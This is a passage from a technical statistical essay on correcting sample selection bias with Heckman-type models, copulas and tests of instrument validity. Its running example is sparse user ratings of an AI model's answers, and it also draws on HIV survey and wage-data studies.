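|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 3 | 10% | −0.92 | 0.09 |
| Uniform, 0 to 3 | 50% | −0.991 | 0.34 |
| Uniform, 0 to 3 | 90% | −0.9994 | 4.4 |
| Uniform, 0 to 10 | 90% | −0.999 | 1.5 |
| Normal, variance 10 | 90% | −0.52 | 0.03 |

With 90% of outcomes missing and a narrow range for the feature, the typical error is more than four times the slope. The average error over all the simulations is small even there (−0.08), so the problem is variance, and an analyst with one dataset would not know whether the estimate was too high or too low. The reassuring result in the last row comes from a feature that varies so widely that recording is nearly certain for some cases and nearly impossible for others.

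Analysts often judge collinearity by the condition number, which grows as the relation between λ and the features gets closer to linear. Many treat values above 20 as a warning, but Honny and Chung found that cut-off unreliable. One of their designs had a condition number of 19.5 and a mean squared error of 0.015, while another had a condition number of 22 and a mean squared error of only 0.004. They recommend finding a valid instrument rather than relying on the cut-off.

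They also simulated weak, medium and strong instruments, using pseudo-R² values of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.20 as guides. Pseudo-R² measures how much a variable improves the prediction of which cases get recorded. A medium instrument generally brought the absolute correlation between λ and the feature below 0.90, and a strong one brought it below 0.85. A request that triples the response rate from 5% to 15% has a pseudo-R² of about 0.045 when the arms are of equal size, so it is not a strong instrument by this scale.

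### A flexible model with and without an instrument

The simulations above all use a linear outcome equation. Someone predicting the quality of an AI system's answers would more likely use a neural network, and Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested the correction in that setting. Howe generated outcomes from a wavy function of one feature,

y = sin(1.5x) + 0.5x + ε

with x spread evenly between −3 and 3 and an error ε with a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance of being recorded fell from about 95% at low x to about 5% at high x, and half of all cases were recorded. Recording also depended on an unobserved normal error that was jointly normal with ε, and in half of the settings on an instrument z. Howe set the error correlation to 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in turn and ran each setting eight times with 2,000 cases.

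Each method combined five neural networks into a prediction with an interval meant to contain 90% of new outcomes. Howe checked the predictions in the region where no more than 30% of cases were recorded. When the error correlation was zero, the standard methods worked well. As the correlation rose, the uncorrected networks got worse, and their intervals contained 77.8% of outcomes at a correlation of 0.6 and 64.4% at 0.9. The intervals from the two-step correction with an instrument contained close to 90% at both correlations. The table shows the results at 0.9.

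| Method | Bias of the prediction | Outcomes inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, instrument in the data | 0.441 | 64.4% |
| Weighting by the true recording probabilities | 0.678 | 43.1% |
| Two-step correction with instrument | 0.002 | 88.9% |
| Two-step correction without instrument | 0.778 | 40.3% |
| Maximum likelihood without instrument | 0.582 | 84.7% |

Weighting did worse than no correction, even though Howe supplied the exact selection probabilities, which no operator would have. Weighting gives the most influence to the recorded cases that were least likely to enter the data. These cases have the most extreme unobserved errors, so they are the least representative of cases with the same features.

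With an instrument, maximum likelihood did as well as the two-step method and estimated the error correlation at 0.90. Without one, it estimated the correlation at 0.14. Its intervals still contained 84.7% of outcomes, but only because the five networks disagreed enough to produce wide intervals around a badly biased prediction. Removing z from the simulation also makes recording depend more heavily on the unobserved error, which makes the problem harder for every method and explains part of the contrast between the two settings. The uncorrected networks' coverage fell to 28.8%, and the two-step correction improved on that by less than twelve points.

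Howe drew the errors from a joint normal distribution, so the normality assumption held exactly in these runs, but this did not fix the estimates because the outcome model was too flexible. Without an instrument, λ depends only on x. A linear outcome equation cannot reproduce the curve of λ, but a neural network can learn the sum of the true function and the selection term as a single function of x. The only remaining evidence of selection is the shape of the scatter of recorded outcomes around their average. Only maximum likelihood uses this evidence, and it was not enough in Howe's runs.

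The same reasoning applies to models that predict ratings from text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent passages of text. Such a model can fit almost any smooth pattern in the conversations, including the one that selection creates, so its operator cannot expect the assumption of normal errors to replace an instrument.

Flexible models can misestimate the error correlation even when there is an instrument. Howe's networks absorbed λ early in training unless he held the error correlation at zero for the first 100 of 1,500 passes through the data. Without that step, maximum likelihood estimated a true correlation of 0.8 as 0.16. The two-step method avoided this problem because it estimates λ before the network is trained on any outcomes, and Howe recommends it as the default.

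### Real outcomes and published benchmark results

Howe then tested the correction on two real datasets, Californian house prices and wine quality, hiding half of the outcomes by a known rule. The rule made cases with high predicted outcomes less likely to be recorded, and also depended on the part of the outcome that a linear prediction missed and on an artificial instrument. In the regions with few recorded cases, the two-step correction had the lowest calibration error (the gap between the stated and actual coverage of its intervals) of all the methods that used only the recorded outcomes. On house prices its error was 0.051, against 0.201 for the uncorrected networks and 0.026 for networks trained on the complete data. On wine the three figures were 0.138, 0.223 and 0.049. No method's 90% intervals reached 90% coverage in those regions, and Howe attributes part of the shortfall on wine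 to non-normal errors. These tests all included an instrument, so they do not show how well the correction would work on real outcomes without one.

Howe studied a case without an instrument using data from Papers with Code, a website that collected test results from machine-learning papers until 2025. Developers choose which datasets to report results on. For each task, Howe took the eight datasets with the most results and used the same variables to explain both the scores and the decision to report them: a measure of the model's performance on other datasets, and the identity of the dataset.

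Of 13 fits, 8 ended with an estimated error correlation of exactly 1 or −1. The other five implied different directions of selection. The correlation was 0.87 for one pair of image-recognition datasets, which would mean developers tend to report unexpectedly good results, and −0.90 for machine translation, which would mean the opposite. Howe presents these figures as a warning, not as estimates. He suggests that page limits at conferences or the release dates of datasets might serve as instruments.

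### Identification without an instrument

Econometricians call a quantity *identified* if, given the assumptions, unlimited data of the available kind would determine it uniquely. The parameters of the Heckman model are identified in this sense without an instrument. *Poisson Regression under Multivariate Sample Selection* (2026) extends this result to count outcomes that pass through several selection steps. Its proof uses joint normality, the curvature of the correction term and features that vary continuously. But a proof of identification does not show how much data an analyst needs. Unlimited data would distinguish even the two versions of the invented assistant, whose recorded ratings differ by only 0.01.

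In other recent work, Honoré and Hu drop both the instrument and the normal distribution. They keep the two linear equations and assume only that the errors are independent of the features. If a feature raises the response rate, everyone who would respond without it would also respond with it. The analyst can draw the distribution of recorded outcomes for the groups with and without the feature, scaling each curve so that the area under it equals that group's response rate. If the analyst shifts one curve by the feature's true effect, the curve for the group without the feature must fit under the other. The analyst can therefore rule out any effect for which it does not fit.

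This produces a range of possible effects instead of a single estimate. In one of Honoré and Hu's examples, the true effect is 1, the error correlation is 0.5, and the feature raises the response rate from 69% to 93%. The range is 0.63 to 1.00. An older method by David Lee, which allows the effect to differ from person to person, gives 0.39 to 1.24. With several features, the possible combinations of effects lie on a single line segment, so choosing a value for one effect determines the others.

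Honoré and Hu applied the method to the wages of Mexican-American and white women in four US states. Their 95% confidence interval for the difference in log wages runs from −0.107 to −0.046. The maximum-likelihood version of the Heckman correction gives −0.078, inside the interval, but the two-step version gives −0.013, outside it. They conclude that the normality assumption is doubtful for women.

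*Locally robust semiparametric estimation of sample selection models without exclusion restrictions* (Pan and Zhang, 2024) obtains a single estimate by assuming that the outcome equation is linear while the response rate is a nonlinear function of the features. Kim and Lee do the same under somewhat different conditions. The idea is to compare interactions that have different features but the same response rate. Suppose users rate 2% of short and long conversations and 5% of medium ones. If selection bias depends only on the response rate, it is equal for short and long conversations, so the difference between their average ratings reflects the effect of length.

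The method fails if the response rate depends on the features only through a single weighted sum, as it does in the probit step of the standard correction. Interactions with the same response rate then have the same weighted sum, so comparing them leaves one unknown too many. An analyst can check whether the response rate has the required nonlinearity, since the log shows who responded. The linear outcome equation is the weak point. If satisfaction itself rises and then falls with length, the analyst will mistake some of that curve for selection, and if a flexible model allows for the curve, the comparison can no longer separate it from selection.

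The choice between these assumptions affects the estimates. Kim and Lee estimated racial and gender wage gaps from the same US survey that Honoré and Hu used, and their estimates often fall outside Honoré and Hu's ranges.

All three methods recover the effects of features but not the level of the outcome. Kim and Lee set the intercept to zero because they cannot separate it from the selection bias. Honoré and Hu do not assume a distribution for the errors, so the outcomes of people who would not respond under any observed conditions could be anything. An operator could use these methods to find out whether longer answers satisfy users more, but not what share of users are satisfied.

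The usual way to recover the level without assuming a distribution is *identification at infinity*, which Pan and Zhang review. It relies on cases that are almost certain to be recorded, because selection bias disappears as the response rate approaches 100%. If some kinds of conversation had response rates of 99%, their ratings would need almost no correction and could be used to estimate the level for the rest. When response rates are only a few per cent, there are no such cases and the method can't be used.

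A different exclusion restriction can also give the level. *A Semiparametric Model Approach to Data Integration under Missing Not at Random* (2026) uses a variable that predicts the outcome but has no effect on recording once the outcome and the other features are known. Zhang and colleagues call this a *shadow variable*. An ordinary instrument, by contrast, affects recording but not the outcome. The 2026 paper models the chance of recording as a logistic function in which the outcome enters linearly and some of the features can enter in any form. It estimates the average over the whole population.

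For a coding assistant, a candidate is whether its program passes a set of automatic tests. Passing predicts satisfaction, and it might affect clicking only through satisfaction. The assumption would fail if users whose programs crash stay in the conversation longer and so have more chances to notice the rating button. An analyst has to justify the assumption from knowledge of the subject, as the 2026 paper says of its own restriction.

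## What the normality assumption contributes and how wrong it can be

A request to rate can be a valid instrument even if most users don't answer it. In the running example, 85% of users give no rating even when asked. The joint normality assumption determines how to extrapolate the average rating from users who do answer to these users.

### The average rating as a function of reluctance

Suppose all users are ordered from the most to the least willing to rate, and let u be a user's position in that order, from 0 to 1. From here on, u measures reluctance, not the error in the outcome equation. A user at u = 0.1 answers whenever the response rate is at least 10%. Kim and Lee give this as a special case of their model. Let m(u) be the average rating that users at position u would give. At a response rate of p, the recorded average is the average of m(u) from 0 to p, while the operator's target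 is the average of m(u) from 0 to 1.

The arm without a request covers positions 0 to 0.05, where m(u) averages 5.0. The request adds positions 0.05 to 0.15, where m(u) averages 5.3. If A is the average among the remaining 85%, the average over all users is

μ = 0.05 × 5.0 + 0.10 × 5.3 + 0.85 × A = 0.78 + 0.85A

The experiment determines the 0.78, but A has to come from a model.

In the Heckman model, a user's position in the line is u = Φ(−v), where v is the error in the selection equation. Since the average outcome changes by ρσ for each unit of v,

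m(u) = μ − ρσΦ⁻¹(u) = 5.81 + 0.39Φ⁻¹(u)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the normal quantile function, which is −1.645 at u = 0.05 and zero at u = 0.5. The model therefore makes m(u) linear in the normal quantile of reluctance. It gives A a value of 5.92.

Suppose instead that m(u) is a straight line in u itself. The line that fits the same data is

m(u) = 4.9 + 4u

Its average is 4.9 + 4 × 0.025 = 5.0 over the first 5% of users and 4.9 + 4 × 0.075 = 5.2 over the first 15%, and these equal the two recorded averages. But its average over all users is 6.9 instead of 5.81, because A is now 7.2.

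Between u = 0.01 and u = 0.15, the two curves are never more than about 0.1 points apart, but they differ by 1.1 points at u = 0.5 and by 2.2 at u = 0.9. The linear version multiplies the gap between the arms by 9.5 and the normal version by about four, so the linear version has the larger standard error, 0.64. Running the experiment for longer would not help the operator choose between the two versions, because ten million more conversations would make both standard errors tiny and leave the two estimates 1.1 points apart.

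### Heavier tails

Econometricians began studying this sensitivity soon after the correction came into use. In *Models for Sample Selection Bias*, Winship and Mare (1992) warn that a selection model is only as good as its assumptions about how selection occurs, citing Arabmazar and Schmidt (1982) and Goldberger (1983). They recommend that researchers report results from several methods.

Marchenko and Genton's 2012 selection-t model keeps the structure of the Heckman model but replaces the normal distribution with Student's t, whose heavier tails make extreme values more common. The tails get heavier as the degrees of freedom decrease. The average outcome is still linear in the selection error, so m(u) is a straight line in the t quantile of u. The table applies this and other shapes to the running example. Every row exactly reproduces the response rates and recorded averages of both arms.

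| Shape of m(u) | Average among the 85% who never answer | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|
| Level at 5.3 beyond u = 0.15 | 5.30 | 5.29 |
| Linear in the t quantile, 3 degrees of freedom | 5.59 | 5.53 |
| Linear in the t quantile, 5 degrees of freedom | 5.70 | 5.63 |
| Linear in the logistic quantile | 5.78 | 5.69 |
| Linear in the normal quantile (Heckman) | 5.92 | 5.81 |
| Linear in u | 7.20 | 6.90 |

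The first row matches the estimate from Zhang and colleagues' assumption about non-response. Heavy tails lead to smaller corrections because they make the most eager raters unusual even among people who rate. Under this assumption, most of the difference between the arms comes from those few users, and less eager users are more alike.

*Heckman selection-t model* (Lachos Davila, Prates and Dey, 2020) developed a faster way to fit the t version by maximum likelihood. In its simulations, the normal version was vulnerable to departures from normality and the t version was more robust. *Robust Modeling Using Non-Elliptically Contoured Multivariate t Distributions* (2016) points out that the t version requires both equations to have the same degrees of freedom. If outcomes are normal but the inclination to respond has heavy tails, the model can represent those tails only by wrongly giving the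 outcomes heavy tails too.

That restriction is awkward for an operator. In a two-arm experiment, any number of degrees of freedom can reproduce the two response rates, so the program has to estimate that number from the spread of the recorded ratings. It then applies the same number to the distribution of people's inclination to respond, and the level of the corrected estimate depends on that distribution. Ratings from 1 to 10 have no long tails, so I expect them to provide little information about how unusual the people most inclined to respond are.

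### Normality or a constant correlation

*A Generalized Heckman Model With Varying Sample Selection Bias and Dispersion Parameters* (2020) argues that the standard model's fragility may come from holding the error correlation constant, not from assuming normal errors. Its model lets both the correlation and the spread of outcomes vary with observed features.

Chernozhukov and colleagues proved that any joint distribution of two variables can be written as a bivariate normal whose correlation changes from point to point. A non-normal model is therefore equivalent to a normal one with a varying correlation, which makes the two hard to tell apart. In British wage data from 1978 to 2013, they found that selection into work varied. Single men with jobs tended to have higher potential wages than similar men without jobs, while the opposite was true among married women.

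A small difference in error correlation between arms can change the estimate. In the earlier thumbs-up example, 59% of ratings were positive at a 5% response rate and 65% at a 15% response rate. If the error correlation was −0.3 in both arms, 80% of users were satisfied. The same ratings would result if 89% of users were satisfied and the correlations were about −0.50 in the arm without a request and −0.58 in the other.

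The second pair of correlations comes from a *copula*, a formula that joins two separate distributions into a joint one. For thumbs, the copula gives the probability that a user both rates and is satisfied, from the response rate, the overall satisfied share and a parameter for the strength of the link. The normal copula gives the bivariate probit with selection. Another common choice, the Frank copula, makes the log odds of satisfaction a straight line in reluctance:

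ln[m(u) / (1 − m(u))] = c + ku

Here m(u) is the share of users satisfied at position u. Fitting the model to the two arms gives a k of about 5.2 and an estimate that about 93% of users who never answer are satisfied, compared with 83% under the normal copula.

### HIV surveys

Epidemiologists have compared copulas on HIV surveys like the one in Botswana. Some people refuse the test because they know or suspect they are infected. The usual instrument is the interviewer's identity.

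*On the assumption of bivariate normality in selection models* (McGovern, Barnighausen and colleagues, 2015) applied several copulas to Zambia's 2007 survey. Among men who took the test, 12% were infected, and the corrected estimate for all men was 21% (95% confidence interval 16% to 25%). Among women who took the test, 16% were infected, and the corrected estimate for all women was 19% (13% to 24%). The estimates were similar across copulas, but the paper's simulations showed that the normal model can be biased when its assumption fails.

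*A Simultaneous Equation Approach to Estimating HIV Prevalence with Non-Ignorable Missing Responses* (Marra, Radice and colleagues, 2016) measured bias in simulated surveys. When the instrument was valid and normality held, the normal selection model had a bias of 1.6% of the true prevalence, compared with 49% for filling in the missing results from observed features. When the instrument was still valid but the unobserved influence was log-normal and the link between features and outcomes was non-normal, the normal model's bias rose to 19.2%, while the best-fitting copula model's was 6.5%. When the instrument also affected HIV status, the normal model's bias was 22% and the copula model's was 17%, so a better distribution did little to correct for an invalid instrument.

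In Marra and colleagues' real data, their preferred copula raised the estimate for men from 19.4% to 26.5% in Swaziland and from 12.1% to 22.9% in Zambia, but only from 14.4% to 14.5% in Zimbabwe. Interviewers were not assigned fully at random, because supervisors matched them to respondents by language and tried to limit travel. The analysis controlled for language and region, and adding the average characteristics of each interviewer's respondents hardly changed the results. The bias in their worst simulated case was 17%. Even if the Zambian estimate were too high by that much, removing the bias would leave 19.6%, still well above 12.1%.

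Clark and Houle (2014), in *Validation, Replication, and Sensitivity Testing of Heckman-Type Selection Models*, independently repeated an earlier normal-model correction for Zambia and estimated prevalence among men at 20.1%, close to the original 21%. The agreement shows that the calculation is reproducible, but it is weak evidence about the people who refused, because both teams used the same survey, instrument and distribution. Lesotho provides a rough outside check, because men's participation rose from 71% in the 2004 survey to 88% in the 2009 survey. Measured prevalence stayed at about 19%, as expected if refusal had caused little bias in 2004, and the model's correction for that year was only −0.3 points. However, prevalence could also have changed over the five years.

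The choice of copula mattered more where fewer people took the HIV test. *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* (McGovern, Canning and Bärnighausen, 2018) studied a rural area of KwaZulu-Natal in South Africa, where 45% of women and 33% of men agreed to a test in 2010. Its two instruments were the interviewer and a 50-rand food voucher that the survey gave to some households late in the year. The table shows the paper's estimates of HIV prevalence, with 95% confidence intervals.

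| Group and instrument | Among those tested | Normal model | Best-fitting copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, voucher | 27% | 33% (23–42) | 39% (31–47) |
| Women, interviewer | 27% | 35% (31–39) | 37% (33–41) |
| Men, voucher | 16% | 28% (12–43) | 33% (19–46) |
| Men, interviewer | 16% | 20% (14–26) | 21% (16–25) |

All the results point to under-counting, and McGovern and colleagues regard them as consistent across instruments and distributions. But for women, with the voucher as the instrument, changing the distribution raises the correction from 6 points to 12. The choice of distribution matters less when interviewers are the instrument, probably because dozens of interviewers produce many response rates, which trace more of m(u) than the voucher's two.

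The national surveys come closer to covering the whole line. *Adjusting HIV prevalence estimates for non-participation* (McGovern, Marra and colleagues, 2015) gives participation rates of 67% to 97% for recent surveys of this type, and Marra and colleagues report that some interviewers obtained a test from everyone they interviewed. The assumed distribution is therefore needed for only a small part of the line. An operator with a 15% response rate is in a worse position than the KwaZulu-Natal researchers.

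Analysts usually choose among copulas with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Like a formal test of normality, it can use only recorded outcomes. In KwaZulu-Natal it selected the normal copula for both sexes in 2009, and the Frank copula for women a year later. Subject knowledge can also guide the choice. As McGovern, Marra and colleagues explain, the normal copula is symmetric, so if the people most likely to be infected are the least likely to take a test, it implies that those least likely to be infected are the most likely to take one. Fear of disclosure might deter only those most likely to be infected, in which case an asymmetric copula is more plausible. The equivalent for ratings would be that anger drives some users to click, while mildly and strongly satisfied users are equally likely to click.

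### Letting the data choose the error distribution

A more flexible approach estimates the error distribution along with the rest of the model. *Type 2 Tobit Sample Selection Models with Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (O'Neill, 2025) replaces the linear formulas in both equations with sums of many small decision trees. One version keeps normal errors, and another uses a Dirichlet process mixture, which blends several bivariate normal distributions, with the number estimated from the data.

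O'Neill tested the version with normal errors on simulated data with an instrument, 2,500 training cases and a nonlinear outcome equation. At an error correlation of 0.9, trees that ignored selection and a linear selection model had errors of about the same size. Using trees in both the selection and outcome equations cut the error by 59% to 69%. Most versions estimated the correlation at 0.88 to 0.92, but one choice of prior lowered the estimate to 0.68. O'Neill left simulation results for the mixture version to a later update of the February 2025 paper.

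The mixture may relax the normality assumption less than its name suggests. O'Neill notes that the analyst can centre the selection error at zero in every component, because the trees already allow the response rate to vary freely. The selection error then has the same standard normal distribution in every component, so a user's reluctance gives no information about which component the user belongs to. Within each component, the average outcome is linear in the selection error. Averaging these lines with fixed weights gives another line, so m(u) is still linear in the normal quantile and the running example again gives 5.81. The mixture changes only the spread of ratings around m(u). If the centres can vary, m(u) can bend, but in the running example only the prior constrains the bend beyond u = 0.15.

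### Effects without a level

Assuming the wrong error distribution tends to distort the estimated level of the outcome more than the estimated effects of features. Toomet and Henningsen simulated 1,000 cases with strongly skewed errors and a valid instrument, then fitted a model that assumed normal errors. Only one of two outcomes was observed in each case. For the outcome observed in 760 cases, the estimated slope was 0.92, close to the true value of 1. The estimated intercept was −0.71, although the true value was zero, and its reported standard error of 0.04 was far too small to indicate an error of that size. The search for the maximum of the likelihood also ran into difficulties.

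Semiparametric estimators accept this division. They keep the selection term but not its normal formula, so the equation for recorded outcomes becomes

E(y | x, w, recorded) = x′β + g(p)

where p is the response rate for interactions with those features and g is an unknown smooth function. Ahn and Powell, in 1993, compared pairs of recorded cases with nearly equal response rates, so that g cancels out of the difference. Newey approximated g with a flexible curve and included it in the regression in place of λ. Das, Newey and Vella, in 2003, also replaced x′β with an unknown function.

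If the operator asks some users to rate, such comparisons no longer need the nonlinear response rate on which Kim and Lee rely. Suppose that users rate 5% of short conversations unasked and 10% when asked, and 10% of long conversations unasked and 20% when asked. The operator can then compare short conversations with a request to long ones without a request, since users rate 10% of both.

As in the methods without an instrument, the intercept cannot be identified, because adding one point to g everywhere and subtracting one from the intercept leaves every recorded average unchanged. In the running example, the two arms give two equations with three unknowns, 5.0 = μ + g(0.05) and 5.2 = μ + g(0.15). The only value of g known in advance is g(1) = 0, which appears in neither equation.

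Heckman in 1990 and Andrews and Schafgans in 1998 recovered the intercept by identification at infinity, which uses an instrument and the fact that selection bias vanishes as the response rate approaches 100%. The stronger the selection, the closer to 100% the response rate must be. With the running example's ρσ of −0.39 and normal errors, the recorded average is too low by 0.01 points at a response rate of 99%, by 0.08 at 90%, by 0.31 at 50% and by 1.05 at 1%. The intercept is even harder to recover from thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings, because, as McGovern, Canning and Bärnighausen observe, yes/no outcomes carry too little information to estimate it without a parametric assumption.

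At response rates near 1%, then, any estimate of the average rating over all users depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of m(u). Suppose a request raises the response rate from 1% to 3%, and the recorded averages are again 5.0 and 5.2. The average over all users is 6.34 if m(u) is linear in the normal quantile, 5.61 if it is linear in the t quantile with 3 degrees of freedom, and 14.9 if it is linear in u. The operator can reject the last shape because 14.9 is impossible on a ten-point scale, but the other two fit the recorded averages equally well, and 97% of users have given no rating in either arm.

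## Which assumptions the recorded data can refute

Several shapes of m(u) fit the ratings in the running example equally well but imply different averages over all users. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proves more generally that for any MNAR model fitted to incomplete data, there is a MAR model that fits the recorded data exactly as well. The two models make different predictions about the unrecorded outcomes, and an analyst cannot choose between them by comparing fit.

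### Why the fit is always equal

The proof starts from a fitted MNAR model, such as a Heckman model. For interactions with given features, the analyst can rewrite the model as a response rate, a distribution of recorded outcomes and a distribution of unrecorded outcomes. The likelihood, which measures the fit, is then

L = ∏(recorded) P(R = 1 | x, w) f(y | x, w, R = 1) × ∏(unrecorded) P(R = 0 | x, w)

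The distribution of unrecorded outcomes, f(y | x, w, R = 0), does not appear in the likelihood because each unrecorded interaction's contribution sums over all possible outcomes, whose probabilities sum to 1. The analyst can therefore replace that distribution with any other without changing the fit. Replacing it with f(y | x, w, R = 1) gives recorded and unrecorded outcomes the same distribution among interactions with the same features, which is what MAR means. No other replacement does this, so each MNAR model has only one MAR counterpart with the same fit.

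The theorem also covers conversations with several ratings. If some users rate the first answer but not the second, the MAR counterpart gives their missing second rating the distribution found among users who gave the same first rating and also rated the second answer.

In the running example, the Heckman model gives an average over all users of 5.81 in both arms. Its MAR counterpart gives 5.0 without the request and 5.2 with it. Both fit the recorded ratings equally well, but the MAR version implies that the request raised the average by 0.2 points. An operator who knows that the request has no effect on ratings can therefore reject MAR. The theorem rules out only tests that use the recorded data alone, and this one also uses outside knowledge about an instrument.

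### What a significant lambda coefficient means

Analysts often test for selection by checking whether the coefficient on λ differs from zero. In the running example, this amounts to comparing the two arms' averages. With 2,500 ratings per arm, the gap of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.07, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Treating the gap as evidence of selection requires exclusion but not joint normality. If there were no selection and the request itself raised ratings by 0.2 points, the coefficient on λ would be the same −0.39.

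Without an instrument, the test also depends on the form of the outcome equation. In the earlier invented example, all users would rate the assistant 5.8 on average at every conversation length, and ρσ is −0.5. The average recorded rating at selection index t is therefore 5.8 − 0.5λ(t). In the MAR counterpart, there is no selection, and the same curve is the average over all users, rising from 4.39 for the shortest conversations to 5.04 for the longest. An analyst who assumes a linear outcome equation will estimate a coefficient of −0.5 on λ in both cases, and it will be significant with enough ratings.

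Molenberghs and colleagues likewise conclude that a test of MAR against a particular MNAR model is valid only if that MNAR model holds. That model's MAR counterpart rarely has a familiar formula, so analysts seldom include it in their comparisons. A Heckman model may fit better than an ordinary linear regression because of selection, or because the regression has the wrong functional form.

An insignificant coefficient isn't good evidence against selection either. With 250 ratings per arm instead of 2,500, the gap of 0.2 would have a standard error of 0.22 and would not be significant. But if the Heckman model were right, the recorded average without a request would still be 0.8 points too low.

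Corradi and Gutknecht (2021), in *Testing for Quantile Sample Selection*, developed two tests to distinguish selection from a misspecified outcome model. The first checks whether the response rate helps predict the distribution of recorded outcomes among cases with the same features. It needs an instrument but doesn't require normal errors or a linear outcome equation. In simulations with a yes/no instrument and 2,000 cases, about half of them recorded, it detected selection in 34% to 39% of samples when the error correlation was 0.25 and in about 90% when it was 0.5. But when there was no selection and the instrument itself affected the outcome, the test rejected the hypothesis of no selection in nearly every sample.

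A rejection could come from selection or from a variable missing from the outcome model. Corradi and Gutknecht separate these explanations by repeating the comparison using only cases with a response rate close to 100%, where selection can hardly bias the results. If the response rate still predicts outcomes among these cases, the outcome model is wrong. They applied both tests to British wages. For men in 1995–1997, the first test rejected, but the second suggested that the cause was a misspecified outcome model. For women, they found evidence of selection in 1998–2000 but not in 1995–1997.

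The test on cases that are almost certain to be recorded was sensitive to its settings in the simulations, and with a yes/no instrument it had little power to detect moderate misspecification. An operator whose highest response rate is 15% has no such cases, so it can use neither this test nor identification at infinity.

### When the ratings contradict the instrument

Since so much depends on the instrument, it helps that some data can prove it invalid. Suppose that a request to rate never changes anyone's opinion and never deters anyone who would have rated unasked. Every thumbs-down that users would leave without the request then also appears with it, along with some extra ones. As a share of all conversations, no rating can be rarer in the request arm:

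P(Y = y, R = 1 | no request) ≤ P(Y = y, R = 1 | request) for every rating y

Huber and Mellace (2014), in *Testing exclusion restrictions and additive separability in sample selection models*, built a test on constraints of this kind. It covers exclusion and a common direction of effect together. The Heckman model and most of its semiparametric relatives assume both, so the test applies to them. These invented figures violate the constraint:

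| Share of all conversations | No request | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 2% | 13% |
| Thumbs-down | 3% | 2% |
| No rating | 95% | 85% |

Three times as many users rate when asked, yet thumbs-down ratings fall from 3% to 2% of conversations. Perhaps the request makes some users more generous, or perhaps some angry users who would have clicked thumbs-down close the request and leave. The test does not distinguish these explanations. *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects* (Miranda, 2026) derives a method that can separate the two kinds of violation when an instrument affects which treatment people take. An operator would have to adapt it to missing ratings.

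For ratings on a scale, Huber and Mellace also compare averages. In the running example, 5% of users rate unasked and 15% rate when asked, so those who would have rated anyway make up a third of the raters in the request arm. Their average rating must lie between the averages of the lowest and highest thirds of that arm's ratings. If the ratings are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 2.5, this range runs from about 2.5 to 7.9. The average in the arm without a request is 5.0, so the instrument passes easily. With the same data, it would pass even if the request had lowered every rating by a point, in which case the corrected average would be about four points too low.

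The test has more power when the instrument brings in fewer extra raters, although such a weak instrument is also less useful for the correction. Suppose 59% of ratings are positive at a 5% response rate. If a request raises the response rate to 15%, any thumbs-up share between 20% and 86% in that arm satisfies the constraints. If it raises the response rate only to 6%, the share has to be between 49% and 66%.

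Huber and Mellace applied their test to two instruments that economists often use in studies of women's wages. One was a husband's income or other family income, on the theory that it affects whether a woman works but not what she could earn. The test rejected this instrument in all four full samples, with p-values below 0.001 for the comparison of averages. It also rejected it in many narrower groups of women with similar education, age or experience, though not in some of the smallest. This fits the observation that people with high earning power tend to marry one another.

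The other instrument was having children, or young children, at home. The test did not reject it in any of four datasets, and the smallest p-value in any group was 0.37. The difference between the two instruments' results may partly reflect the test's power, since in the full samples the income instrument changed the employment rate by at most 5 percentage points, while children changed it by 5 to 15. Women who expect low wages may also have more children, which would violate exclusion without necessarily breaking the constraints.

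*A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) explains that violating similar constraints in studies of treatment effects proves that an instrument is invalid, but satisfying them is not evidence that it is valid, even in a large dataset.

### Testing exclusion by itself

*Testing for Instrument Independence in the Selection Model* (Kitagawa, 2008) develops a test that remains valid even if a request for feedback encourages some users to respond and deters others. The test assumes only that the distribution of outcomes over all users is the same in every arm. Suppose 45% of all users in one arm leave a thumbs-up and 60% of all users in another leave a thumbs-down. If the distribution is the same in both arms, at least 45% of users must be satisfied and at least 60% dissatisfied, which is impossible because the total is 105%.

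In general, the analyst takes the largest share that each outcome reaches in any arm, as a percentage of all interactions, and adds these shares. Kitagawa calls the total the *integrated envelope*. If it exceeds 100%, no distribution of outcomes is compatible with exclusion. He also proved that if it doesn't exceed 100%, at least one distribution is compatible, so no other test of exclusion alone could reject with unlimited data.

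In the table of thumbs above, the total is 13% + 3% = 16%, so those figures are compatible with exclusion if the request deters some users from rating. The total can't exceed the sum of the arms' response rates, which is 20% when the rates are 5% and 15%. With those rates, an operator could not refute exclusion by itself, however strongly the request distorted the ratings.

Response rates are much higher in wage data. Kitagawa used British data to test an instrument for employment that other economists had used, a measure of the income people would receive if they were out of work. The test rejected its validity, and that rejection does not depend on any assumption about the distribution of wages or how people decide to work.

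When two arms have the same true share of an outcome, sampling error tends to make the larger of the two observed shares too high. The estimated total is then not normally distributed, and the ordinary bootstrap gives the wrong critical values. Kitagawa therefore estimates which shares are tied before resampling.

These tests concern the instrument's effect on outcomes. Chernozhukov and colleagues use *selection exclusion* to mean the assumption that the instrument doesn't change the error correlation. Data from two arms can't test it, because fitting the model already uses all four observed numbers.

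### Testing for normal errors

The distribution of the recorded outcomes around their average provides some evidence about normality. In a Heckman model, even correctly estimated residuals for recorded cases aren't normal, because selection removes part of the distribution of v. But the error correlation and the response rate determine how skewed and heavy-tailed the residuals should be.

*A GMM-Based Test for Normal Disturbances of the Heckman Sample Selection Model* (Pfaffermayr, 2014) compares the averages of the third and fourth powers of the residuals from the two-step correction with the values that the model predicts. If the errors are normal, the test statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so the analyst rejects normality at the 5% level when the statistic exceeds 5.99. The test also requires each error to have the same variance across cases, so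 it can reject when the errors are normal but their variance differs between cases.

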